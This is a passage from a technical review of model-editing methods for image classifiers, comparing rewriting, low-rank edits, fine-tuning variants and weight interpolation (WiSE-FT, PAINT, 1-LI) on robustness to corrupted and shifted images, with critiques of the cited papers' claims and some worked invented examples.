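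Label training can make a network predict the training class too often, as with the teapots. Output collision doesn't have that problem, but it has a trivial solution. If both pictures pass through the edited layer, as in the formula above, setting all of that layer's weights to zero makes the two outputs identical, which brings the loss to zero but leaves the classifier useless. Training starts far from this point and normally stops long before reaching it, but shrinking the layer's outputs still lowers the loss. Rewriting avoids this problem because its target is fixed.

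### How many weights each version trains

Take a VGG16 convolution with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels:

| Edit | Weights trained |
|---|---|
| Rank-one 1 × 1 update | 512 + 512 = 1,024 |
| Local fine-tuning | 512 × 512 × 9 = 2,359,296 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 138 million |

Local fine-tuning of this layer trains 2,304 times as many weights as the rank-one update, and full fine-tuning trains almost 60 times as many as local fine-tuning.

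Local fine-tuning doesn't always change fewer weights than global fine-tuning, because layers vary greatly in size. The first convolution of a VGG16 has only 1,728 weights, whereas the first of the three fully connected layers at the end has about 103 million, roughly three quarters of the network's total. Local fine-tuning of that layer trains seven times as many weights as global fine-tuning of all 13 convolutions.

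### Feature distortion

Training more layers can damage features unrelated to the edit, such as those that distinguish breeds of dog when the edit is for snowy roads. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offer one explanation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They divide a network into a head, the last layer, and a feature extractor, everything before it. Full fine-tuning trains both, while linear probing trains only the head.

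An invented example shows the mechanism. The correct rule is y = 20x₁ + 20x₂. The pretrained extractor computes a single feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂, which is correct except for its scale. The head multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at zero. In all the training data x₂ is zero, so the network learns only from examples such as the input (1, 0) with the answer 20.

Linear probing raises v to 20/3. The network then computes 20x₁ + 20x₂, which is right for every input.

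Full fine-tuning trains v and the extractor's two coefficients together. The coefficient of x₂ gets no gradient, because x₂ is always zero in the training data, so it stays at 3. If b is the coefficient of x₁ and the training steps are very small, b² − v² keeps its initial value of 9. Training ends when vb = 20, which happens at v = 4 and b = 5, so the network computes 20x₁ + 12x₂. It fits the training data perfectly but outputs 12 instead of 20 for the input (0, 1).

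The head has adapted to a feature that changed for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones. Stopping early doesn't help in this example, because as v rises from 0 to 4, the answer for (0, 1) rises only from 0 to 12, well short of 20. Doing the linear probing first does help. If fine-tuning starts from v = 20/3, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues call this two-step procedure LP-FT.

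They prove that, in two-layer linear networks, full fine-tuning has a higher error on the shifted data than linear probing throughout training if the pretrained features are close enough to perfect and the shifted data contains directions missing from the training data. On data like the training data, full fine-tuning has a lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them.

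Their experiments with real networks gave the same pattern. The averages cover six training datasets and ten shifted test sets:

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary test data (%) | Accuracy on shifted test data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Which method did better depended on the size of the shift. After training on ImageNet photographs, a CLIP model scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R with full fine-tuning and 70.6% with linear probing. On ImageNetV2, a much smaller shift, full fine-tuning was slightly ahead (71.5% against 69.7%). Kumar and colleagues also gave both methods an unfair advantage by choosing the settings and stopping point on the shifted test data. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

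The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In a ResNet-50 trained on animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test pictures by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. The features of ordinary pictures moved more, as predicted, but in the linear example the unfamiliar direction didn't move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far, so its advantage may come simply from keeping the network close to where it started.

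The result also depends on good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on shifted pictures too (71% against 66%).

### Networks that already have a working head

Kumar and colleagues' theory covers a new task whose head starts out random or zero. A model edit usually starts from a classifier whose head already works, and output collision doesn't use the head. Kumar and colleagues also measured accuracy on shifted versions of the new task, so their results are more relevant to the robustness of the edit than to the OOD penalty on the original task.

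In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured something closer to the original-task penalty. They fine-tuned classifiers on each of eight altered versions of ImageNet in turn and measured the change in accuracy on the other seven. In their main experiments, every network already had a head trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average change in percentage points for three of these networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and LAION-2B is a collection of two billion captioned web images.

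| Network | First trained on | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −5.2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |

Full fine-tuning reduced the LAION-2B network's average accuracy, initially 61.5%, by well over half. LP-FT hardly lessened the drop, which makes sense if the head was already good. So full fine-tuning can do severe damage even when the head isn't random, and LP-FT, the remedy Kumar and colleagues proposed, doesn't prevent that damage.

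However, the collapse depended heavily on the training settings. The same network lost only 4.8 points when trained with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00001, instead of gradient descent with momentum at 0.001. Both runs trained all the layers.

Training fewer layers did not always help either. For the ResNet-50, linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning, mainly because it lost more than 35 points after training on sketches or drawings. Hwang and colleagues noticed that full fine-tuning changed the output of one matrix in the sixth block of the LAION-2B network unusually strongly. When they froze that matrix and trained everything else, the loss grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points. Where linear probing did preserve robustness, it also learned less. On ImageNet-A, the LAION-2B network reached 77.2% accuracy on the training pictures with linear probing and 100% with full fine-tuning.

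Small training sets made the damage worse, which is a concern for edits that use only a few pictures. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet, its accuracy fell on both ordinary and shifted pictures. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fully fine-tuning vision transformers on little data often makes them perform worse, even with LP-FT.

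LP-FT might fail when a task needs a feature the network lacks. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation, based on a network that has all but one of the features it needs. Linear probing makes the old features compensate for the missing one. Once the new feature appears, the head has to readjust, and the old features get distorted in the process. In the paper's simulation with 20 old features and one new one, LP-FT ended up with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Training the earlier layer much more slowly than the head almost eliminated the distortion.

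Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite on their animal pictures, where LP-FT beat a higher learning rate for the head, perhaps because that task needed few new features. Boursier and Flammarion's proof also takes the ratio of the two learning rates to infinity, so it helps little in choosing a ratio for a deep network.

Full fine-tuning can also improve robustness on the new task when the original model is bad at it. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all of a CLIP model on ImageNet. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 68.3% to 81.3%, while its average accuracy on shifted data fell from 59.4% to 54.1%. But when they trained the same kind of model to recognise animals in camera-trap photographs, its accuracy at locations not in the training data rose from 15.2% to 64.1%. The original model had little robustness to lose on this task. Full fine-tuning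 may also improve robustness on CLIP's other weak tasks, such as judging the distance to a car, rather than reduce it as it did on ImageNet.

### Training settings

Brown and colleagues found that workable learning rates ran from 0.00001, for some label training of later layers, to 100, for some direct low-rank edits and rewriting. A learning rate multiplies a gradient, so it doesn't by itself measure how far an edit moves the weights. Gradients can differ enormously in size between a label loss and a collision loss, and between a full matrix and two thin factors. Using one learning rate for every method would leave some edits with no effect and make others diverge. Brown and colleagues therefore ran preliminary tests to find a sensible range for each model and method, then searched a grid within it.

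They allowed up to 10,000 passes through the editing data, because with fewer passes a low learning rate could make a method appear to fail. Training stopped sooner if accuracy on the editing validation set fell below half of its best value so far. This rule mainly saves computing time, because the outcome depends on which weights they kept, and they chose those with the highest editing validation accuracy. That criterion doesn't penalise damage to the original task, whereas Santurkar and colleagues limited how much ordinary accuracy could be lost. They also ran rewriting and direct low-rank editing repeatedly, which gave those two methods more chances of a lucky score.

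Choosing settings only by success on the new task can damage a model's other abilities. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The setting with the best tool-use score caused severe losses on other tasks. A lower learning rate with smaller batches scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on a set of earlier abilities. Most of the losses in their experiments were in tasks that require written output, such as code and mathematics. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU stayed fairly stable, so an editor who checked only MMLU could miss the losses.

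Joshi and colleagues found that, on two of three tasks, ordinary fine-tuning nearly matched a method designed to prevent forgetting, once they chose settings based on both how much the model learned and how much it retained. On the third, a set of bar-exam questions, the specialised method kept a clear lead. These results show that a comparison between methods can depend on how carefully researchers tune each one, although the runs used far more data than a typical edit.

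*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that low learning rates need many more training steps, and that mixing some of the original training data into fine-tuning allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. The safe range of learning rates may also differ between models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that language models with longer pretraining forget more readily and have sharper loss surfaces, meaning that small weight changes affect the loss more.

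Batch normalisation can spread an edit to layers that the editor meant to leave alone. It rescales each channel using its mean and variance, and many image classifiers apply it after every convolution. During training, the network keeps running averages of these statistics for later use. Freezing the weights doesn't freeze these averages, because they aren't weights. If an editor trains on snow pictures in the usual training mode, the averages throughout the network drift toward those of snow pictures, even if only one layer's weights are being updated. PyTorch, which Brown and colleagues used, by default replaces a tenth of each average at every step, so after 22 steps the original value makes up less than 10% of the average. To prevent this drift, Brown and colleagues kept the original statistics fixed.

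## The methods compared on corrupted images

Brown and colleagues applied these methods to two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a VGG16 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), and tested the edited networks on corrupted pictures. The edits came from their 136 synthetic tasks, each of which gives one concept a new style. They measured how much an edit lowered accuracy on corrupted ImageNet (the original-task penalty) and how much accuracy on the editing task fell when its test pictures were blurry or noisy (the editing-task penalty). They present the results in charts and describe them in words, so this comparison ranks the methods without giving exact losses.

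### Two comparisons of different edits

The two penalties come from different sets of edited networks:

| | Editing-task penalty | Original-task penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG16 and ViT | VGG16 |
| Test pictures | editing validation sets under 19 corruptions, at 5 severities | ImageNet-C, at 5 severities |
| Methods | rewriting, direct low-rank editing, global fine-tuning for output collision, global fine-tuning on labels, full fine-tuning | rewriting, local fine-tuning for output collision |
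| Edited layer | the best one for each task | average over all layers tried |

For the editing-task penalty, Brown and colleagues tried several layers on each task and kept the one whose edit scored highest on uncorrupted validation images. For the original-task penalty, they averaged over every layer they tried, including layers that someone editing a model would reject. They also averaged over tasks and kinds of corruption, giving one number per method at each severity.

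An average over layers can favour the wrong method. In this invented example, the numbers are original-task penalties in percentage points:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | −12 | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| Method Q | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Method Q has the better average, but method P is the better choice for editing a middle or late layer. The published average therefore doesn't predict the damage from an edit to a well-chosen layer.

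Rewriting is also the only method for which the paper describes results on both penalties. Direct low-rank editing, for example, did poorly on the editing task, but the original-task chart leaves it out, so we can't tell whether it protected the rest of the network.

### Losses from every method

Every method had a negative penalty. This was almost certain on the editing task, because an unedited network would also lose accuracy on corrupted images. The ranking of methods on a single network is still informative, since the unedited network's drop in accuracy is the same in every comparison.

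A negative original-task penalty is better evidence of harm because it is measured against the unedited network. But the chart covers only two methods on one network. Brown and colleagues title this finding "Editing nearly always degrades model robustness", a claim these results are too narrow to support without their separate experiments on CLIP.

Part of the harm may also come from a general decline in accuracy. In the vehicles-on-snow task, VGG16's ordinary ImageNet accuracy generally fell as the edit got stronger. The paper doesn't calculate effective robustness for the synthetic edits, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy loss on corrupted images came from a general decline.

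### Rewriting against local fine-tuning

At all five severities, rewriting reduced VGG16's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet less than local fine-tuning for output collision did. The five results are not fully independent, because they use the same edited networks and underlying photographs, with only the strength of the corruption changed.

The error bars on the chart are standard deviations across tasks, layers and corruption types. They partly reflect that some corruptions are much harder than others, and they don't measure the uncertainty in the difference between the methods. Both methods face the same tasks and corruptions, so it would be more useful to subtract one method's penalty from the other's in each case and look at the spread of the differences.

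Both methods change a single layer, so the number of layers can't explain the result, but the number of trained weights might. In a VGG16 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels, local fine-tuning trains about 4,600 times as many weights as Brown and colleagues' version of rewriting. But rewriting also has a derived direction and a fixed target, whereas local fine-tuning for output collision can lower its loss by shrinking the layer's outputs. That could damage ImageNet accuracy regardless of how many weights the method trains.

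Santurkar and colleagues' ablation came closer to isolating rank, but it measured how many errors the edit corrected, not what happened on corrupted ImageNet.

Two known flaws in the experiment probably made rewriting perform worse. One is the coding error described earlier, in which Brown and colleagues subtracted the average key before computing C. The correct C gives the direction that disturbs the stored keys least, so the direction from the faulty code must disturb them at least as much.

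The extra disturbance is easy to calculate for the average key, μ. Write Σ for the matrix that the faulty code computes. Apart from a constant factor, the correct matrix is Σ + μμᵀ. The edit's effect on μ, relative to its effect on the new key k*, is then larger with the faulty code by a factor of

1 + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ − (μᵀΣ⁻¹k*)² / (k*ᵀΣ⁻¹k*)

This factor is never less than one. In the two-channel example from the section on rewriting, the average key is (1, 0.8). The correct direction (1, −0.8) applies 0.36 of the intended change to this key, while the faulty direction (1, 0) applies the full change, which is 2.8 times as much. Rewriting would probably have had a larger lead with correct code, although accuracy depends on more than how far one layer's outputs move.

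The other flaw is that the training and test pictures overlap, by about 108 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures on average and at most 520. Even if an edit corrected all of them, this could hide at most about one percentage point of damage, and usually about 0.2. The overlap should help local fine-tuning more than rewriting, because local fine-tuning trains thousands of times as many weights and so can memorise pictures more easily.

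### How well the edits themselves held up

On the editing task, rewriting had the smallest penalty. Global fine-tuning for output collision came next, followed by global fine-tuning on labels from layer *l* forward. This order was the same for VGG16 and the ViT. Full fine-tuning followed no common trend across the two networks, and direct low-rank editing did poorly on both. (The paper's formula makes losses negative, but its text calls a smaller loss a "lower" penalty, so its "increasing order" means growing losses.)

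If the number of trained weights determined robustness, the methods should line up by size. Taking layer 10 of VGG16 as an example, they only partly do:

| Method | Layers changed | Weights trained | Result on the editing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 10 | 512 | smallest penalty |
| Direct low-rank editing, rank one | 10 | 1,024 | poor |
| Global fine-tuning for output collision | 1–10 | 7.6 million | larger penalty than rewriting |
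| Global fine-tuning on labels | 10–16 | 133 million | larger still |
| Full fine-tuning | 1–16 | 138 million | no common trend |

If we leave out direct low-rank editing and full fine-tuning, the table fits the size explanation well. But the three remaining methods also train toward different targets, and the two global ones change opposite ends of the network, so any of these differences could explain the order. Full fine-tuning trains only 4% more weights than global fine-tuning from layer 10, so size gives little reason to expect the two to behave differently.

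Direct low-rank editing is the clearest exception. Brown and colleagues attribute "some of the effectiveness" of rewriting to low rank in their main text, but in an appendix they still credit the rank restriction alone. Low rank may well help an edit succeed on uncorrupted images, but it was evidently not enough to keep the edit working on corrupted ones.

The difference could come from the input direction, which direct low-rank editing trains instead of deriving. A trained direction can adapt to details of the training images, such as fine texture, that blurring removes. The moving target could also be responsible. To separate the two explanations, one could first give direct low-rank editing the fixed target, then fix its input direction as well.

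If the derived direction does help here, that would be somewhat surprising, because Liu and colleagues found that using C made an edit to a language model more sensitive to rephrasing. Rewriting might therefore be fragile when corruption changes its keys, but any such effect in these image classifiers was too small to eliminate its lead.

The penalties also depend on how Brown and colleagues chose their edits. They picked layers, settings and repeated runs by accuracy on clean validation images, which favours edits that did well on those images by chance. Some of that chance advantage probably disappears on corrupted images, which makes the penalty look larger. Rewriting and direct low-rank editing each had about ten runs to choose from, so this should inflate their penalties more than those of the other methods. It can't explain the gap between the two, because both had about the same number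 of runs.

How well an edit would work in bad weather or with a poor camera depends on both its penalty and its clean editing accuracy, so the edit with the smallest penalty may not work best. The paper charts the two side by side.

### Do smaller updates preserve more robustness?

Brown and colleagues conclude that editing fewer parameters can preserve more of the original network's robustness. As evidence, they write that rewriting had a smaller original-task penalty than full fine-tuning. But the chart they cite compares rewriting only with local fine-tuning for output collision. Full fine-tuning appears in the neighbouring charts of editing accuracy and editing-task penalty, neither of which measures damage to the original task.

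The statement could still be true, but the VGG16 results don't test it. Full fine-tuning badly damaged some of the networks that Hwang and colleagues tested, though in other cases it did less damage than training only the head. In the CLIP experiments, which do include full fine-tuning, some single-layer edits kept more robustness than full fine-tuning and others kept less. Brown and colleagues therefore write that the capacity of an update "cannot be the only factor in play".

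Brown and colleagues also softened the claim between versions of the paper. In the original abstract, which accompanied a 2023 workshop presentation entitled *Robustness of edited neural networks*, they wrote that robustness is "best preserved by more constrained techniques that modify less of the model". They presented direct low-rank editing and 1-layer interpolation as new methods with strong generalisation. In the abstract of the July 2023 revision, they dropped the sentence about constrained techniques and presented only 1-layer interpolation as new. They now write that the size of the damage depends on "the editing algorithm and layers chosen", whereas the earlier abstract mentioned only the algorithm.

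The revised wording fits the results better because direct low-rank editing, a highly constrained method, had poor robustness on the editing task, and the choice of layer made a difference in the CLIP experiments. The abstract no longer includes the claim that smaller edits are safer, so anyone who cites the paper for that rule is relying on the earlier wording.

Another problem for the rule is that Brown and colleagues tuned for editing accuracy alone. If local fine-tuning reached a higher editing accuracy than rewriting, part of its extra damage may come from making a stronger edit. A fairer test would compare the original-task penalties of edits with equal editing accuracy, or maximise editing accuracy under a fixed limit on damage. Brown and colleagues tried to tune every method well, but they acknowledge that more tuning might have improved some of them.

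They also note that the study covers only shifts in natural images and no language models. They leave open whether direct low-rank editing can extend a correction to classes absent from its training images, as rewriting did in Santurkar and colleagues' experiments.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of this comparison from 2024 to 2026, or a direct follow-up that measures the same penalties for the same range of methods. Related work has continued, but it measures other things.

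In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) report the closest later test on Vision Transformers (ViTs). They edited two ViTs to correct one misclassified picture at a time, drawing on 2,354 photographs from Flickr and 1,952 AI-generated pictures. The photographs included volleyballs misclassified as basketballs, and the generated pictures had oil-painting styles or stage lighting. After each edit, they measured generalisation, the network's accuracy on other pictures from the same group, and locality, the share of unrelated pictures for which its prediction stayed the same.

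Yang, Huang and colleagues tested locality on 2,071 pictures about which the unedited network was undecided, taken from ImageNet, ImageNet-R and a collection of sketches. They chose undecided cases because most ImageNet validation pictures are easy, so a small edit rarely changes the network's predictions for them. The test includes shifted data, but locality differs from the original-task penalty because a changed prediction reduces locality even if the old prediction was wrong. Using borderline pictures also exaggerates how often an edit changes the prediction for an ordinary one.

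The results support a limited version of the claim about smaller updates. The authors' own method trains a second network to choose which weights to change. When they reduced the share of the network's weights being changed from 12.4% to 0.83%, locality improved but generalisation got worse. LoRA also preserved locality and generalised poorly. Changing fewer weights limited side effects, but at least part of the benefit came from making a weaker correction. Comparing penalties without matching editing accuracy has the same problem.

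The choice of weights also mattered. When Yang, Huang and colleagues changed randomly selected weights, making up less than 1.65% of the network, the trade-off was much worse than with their chosen weights. ROME, the language-model version of rewriting, also did poorly. This is compatible with rewriting's good result on Brown and colleagues' ViT, because the later experiment edited the model to give misclassified pictures their correct labels and had no restyled copies to match with originals.

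For convolutional networks, the nearest evidence is the backdoor study by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues. Besides the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, they repaired a classifier trained on ImageNet, with these results:

| Repair | Cleaned pictures used | Overall accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 68.66 | 33.73 |
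| Fine-tuning | 20 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| Rewriting the final layer | 1 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Rewriting, layer chosen for the fault | 1 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
| Rewriting, layer chosen for the fault | 20 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

With one cleaned picture, rewriting the final layer lowered overall accuracy by 1.18 points, compared with 3.10 for fine-tuning, and was far better at disabling the backdoor. With ten pictures, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.39 points, less than rewriting did with one. So rewriting's advantage in ordinary accuracy depends partly on how little data the editor has. These figures are for ordinary pictures and don't measure how much the repairs lower accuracy on corrupted ones.

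Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also tested whether a repair still worked when the trigger moved. They repaired a network whose backdoor worked with the trigger in several positions, using one picture with the trigger at the bottom right. The attack's success rate fell from 99.74% to 6.36% at the bottom right, and to between 8.95% and 9.47% in the three other positions they report. The repair held up well, but moving the trigger is probably an easier test than blurring the picture. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, so a moved trigger should produce much the same keys, while blur changes the keys themselves.

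*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* still uses the vehicles-on-snow task. It reports that its method raised a CLIP classifier's accuracy on the snow photographs from 55.2% to 72.7%, while a baseline that matches representations one picture at a time reached 72.0%. The test set had about 105 pictures, so the difference is less than one picture. The paper doesn't report how either edit performs when the snow photographs are blurred or noisy.

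## Blending the edited layer with the original weights

An editor can also limit damage after training, by moving the edited weights part of the way back to where they started. Weight interpolation averages the original weights W and the edited weights W′ entry by entry:

(1 − α)W + αW′ = W + α(W′ − W)

The factor α scales the edit, so α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 gives the edited one. If the edit raised a weight from 0.8 to 1.2, α = 0.25 sets it to 0.9. The blend is a single network the same size as the original, so it takes no more compute to run, and an editor can try many values of α without retraining.

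Brown and colleagues blended the weights of a single edited layer with the original weights, a method they called 1-layer interpolation (1-LI). It builds on WiSE-FT and PAINT, two methods for fine-tuning whole CLIP models.

### WiSE-FT

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. They tested the blends on ImageNet and on five shifted versions of it, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches. The table gives their results for a large CLIP model.

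| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned, blended at α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Last layer fine-tuned, blended at α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |

Fine-tuning all layers cost 4.8 points on the shifted sets. Blending more than recovered the loss and also slightly raised ordinary accuracy.

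In this experiment, the smaller update preserved more robustness only without blending. Before blending, training only the last layer kept four points more accuracy under distribution shift than training every layer. With blending, training every layer did better on both measures, even when Wortsman and colleagues picked the best α for each column of the table.

The benefit of averaging is easiest to see in the last layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix to get the class scores. Averaging two versions of that matrix averages their scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the gap between the top two scores was wider for original CLIP on shifted pictures and for the fine-tuned classifier on ordinary ones. When scores are averaged, the top class usually comes from the model with the wider gap, so the blend tends to match whichever model is better suited to the picture.

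This shortcut doesn't exist when all layers change. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights gives a network no better than chance. Averaging works better for a fine-tuned model because its training started from the weights it is later averaged with. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, every blend was at least as accurate as a straight line between the accuracies of the original and fine-tuned models. That line is a natural baseline because giving a random share α of the pictures to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the original would reach it without blending.

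Blending also makes the choice of learning rate less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under distribution shift up to 8 points apart, so the more robust one could not have been identified from ordinary test data. Blending removed the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and robustness even at a learning rate that had badly hurt robustness. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the data the model will face.

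### PAINT

Ilharco and colleagues worked on a problem closer to model editing, which is to improve CLIP on a task it does badly without harming what it already does well. Their method, PAINT (Patching with Interpolation), has two steps:

1. Fine-tune CLIP on the new task. The final classification layer, which comes from CLIP's encoding of the class names, stays frozen, so the model can still work with any list of classes.
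2. Blend the result with the original weights, using the α with the highest average of new-task and ImageNet accuracy on held-out validation pictures.

On the nine tasks where CLIP was weak, PAINT raised accuracy by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. This is a good result, but α was tuned on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and accuracy could have fallen much more on a sensitive test set such as ImageNet-A.

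Patching also improved accuracy on classes left out of training. Training on half of the SVHN digit classes raised accuracy on the other half from 72.8% to 88.9%. Fine-tuning usually harmed other classes in Santurkar and colleagues' experiments, but those used only a few training images, while PAINT used thousands and froze the final layer.

Ilharco and colleagues also traded old accuracy for new by stopping early, lowering the learning rate or penalising distance from the original weights. Varying α reproduced the same trade-offs, so interpolation's main advantage in their tests was needing one training run instead of many. Wortsman and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted data and found a larger advantage, because no single training setting they varied could match the blends.

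PAINT worked better on larger models, whose weights stayed more similar to the originals during fine-tuning, and worse on ResNets than on vision transformers of similar size. It also helped when a small CLIP model learned the nine tasks one after another. Ordinary fine-tuning left the model's combined accuracy on the new tasks and ImageNet 4.6 points below the original model's, while blending after each task raised it to 11 points above the original's.

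### One layer at a time

1-LI is PAINT with training restricted to one layer. In that layer, blending has an exact meaning. The earlier layers are frozen, so the edited layer gets the same input x whatever α is, and before the nonlinearity its output is

(1 − α)Wx + αW′x

The blended layer's output is the average of the old output and the new one. When every layer changes, the inputs of the later layers also change, so this holds only in the first layer.

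Brown and colleagues tried blending on VGG16 with the vehicles-on-snow task, using both local fine-tuning for output collision and rank-one direct low-rank editing. For the rank-one edit, blending replaces the update UVᵀ with αUVᵀ. With both methods, the trade-off curves between snow and ImageNet accuracy were roughly concave, so the first half of the gain on snow came with less than half of the total loss on ImageNet.

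Their main experiment used CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, with training settings adapted from PAINT's code. They edited it for MNIST, SVHN and KITTI, either in one layer or in all layers, and measured accuracy along the path from α = 0 to α = 1. The results come as curves:

| Task | Better trade-off between task and ImageNet accuracy | Values of α at which some single layer beat full fine-tuning on ImageNet-C |
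|---|---|---|
| MNIST | full fine-tuning | near 1 only |
| SVHN | full fine-tuning | near 1 only |
| KITTI | a single later layer, in some cases | all those measured |

Editing other single layers did worse on ImageNet-C than full fine-tuning, and the pattern on ImageNet-R was similar. The best layer to edit depended on the task. Earlier layers did better than later ones on SVHN, but a later layer did best on KITTI. The best of several single-layer edits is also more likely to beat one full fine-tuning run than an edit to a layer chosen in advance.

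Editing a single layer may work better than full fine-tuning on KITTI because the dataset has so little training data. By default, PAINT trains for 2,000 steps with 128 images per step. If Brown and colleagues kept that default, training went through KITTI's 6,347 images about 40 times, but through MNIST's 55,000 fewer than five times. Full fine-tuning can easily overfit when it repeats a small dataset that often, although confirming this explanation would require a test on equally small subsets of MNIST.

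Accuracy on ImageNet-C generally fell as α rose, so 1-LI reduced the damage but didn't make CLIP more robust than it was originally. WiSE-FT, by contrast, raised accuracy under distribution shift above the original model's. The difference probably comes from the training data. Wortsman and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which helps a model recognize sketches of ImageNet objects, but training on digits doesn't help it classify a blurred photograph of a dog.

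### A hint of effective robustness

Brown and colleagues suggest that single-layer edits may have effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on shifted data than their accuracy on unshifted data predicts. Full fine-tuning had the better trade-off on MNIST and SVHN. They reason that if accuracy on ImageNet-C simply followed accuracy on ImageNet, full fine-tuning should also have done better on ImageNet-C at every α, but it didn't.

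The argument has a gap, because a better trade-off curve doesn't imply higher ImageNet accuracy at the same α. These numbers are invented:

| Edit | MNIST accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, α = 0.5 | 98 | 75 |
| Full fine-tuning, α = 1 | 99 | 68 |
| One layer, α = 1 | 95 | 73 |

Full fine-tuning has the better trade-off here, since its blend at α = 0.5 beats the one-layer edit on both tasks. But at α = 1 the one-layer edit has five points more ImageNet accuracy, so it should also do better on ImageNet-C, even with no effective robustness. Editing one layer often changes the model less than editing all of them, so the two edits can differ in strength at the same α. This would also explain why the one-layer edit's advantage on MNIST and SVHN appeared only near α = 1, where full fine-tuning has changed the model most.

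A chart at the start of the paper gives better evidence because it plots ImageNet-R accuracy directly against ImageNet accuracy, so the comparison doesn't depend on α. Brown and colleagues describe 1-LI's effective robustness as "stand-out" in the caption, but in the main text they present it only as a possibility for future work. They give no values of ρ for the edited models or the original CLIP, so the effect isn't established.

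Earlier work found that effective robustness declines during fine-tuning of either the full model or only the last layer. It isn't known whether it also declines when only an early layer is trained.

### Monotone linear interpolation

Choosing α is easy if a higher value always means a stronger edit and more damage. Monotone linear interpolation means that the loss changes in only one direction along the straight line between two sets of weights. Researchers first observed it between a network's random starting weights and its trained weights. In fine-tuning, the corresponding pattern is that accuracy on the new task rises with α while accuracy on the original task falls. Brown and colleagues also found this pattern for single-layer and rank-one edits, and believe they were the first to do so.

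They note that one can prove it when only the last layer changes and the loss is convex, but they don't write the proof out. It goes as follows. Let h be the last layer's input for some picture. The class scores are then

z(α) = (1 − α)Wh + αW′h

which move in a straight line as α goes from 0 to 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in the scores, so along a straight line its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points. The average loss over all training pictures, L(α), is then convex in α as well.

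Suppose training has reached the lowest possible loss, so that L is lowest at α = 1. For any α < β < 1, convexity implies that L(β) is at most a weighted average of L(α) and L(1). Since L(1) is no larger than L(α), neither is L(β). So the loss never rises as the weights move from the original to the edited ones. If W minimises the loss on the original task, the same argument in reverse shows that the original-task loss never falls.

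The proof concerns the loss on training data, and test accuracy can behave differently. In the last-layer experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 73.4% at α = 0 to 75.9% at α = 0.5, then fell to 72.6% at α = 1. The proof also holds only if W′ is a minimum on the line. If training overshoots, the loss can reach its lowest point earlier, for example at α = 0.8, and then rise.

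For any earlier layer, the nonlinear layers that follow keep the scores from changing linearly as the weights are blended, so L needn't be convex and only experiments can show whether the pattern holds. The pattern fails in some networks trained from scratch, typically when the weights have moved far. Brown and colleagues suspect that this doesn't happen with edits because they stay close to the original weights.

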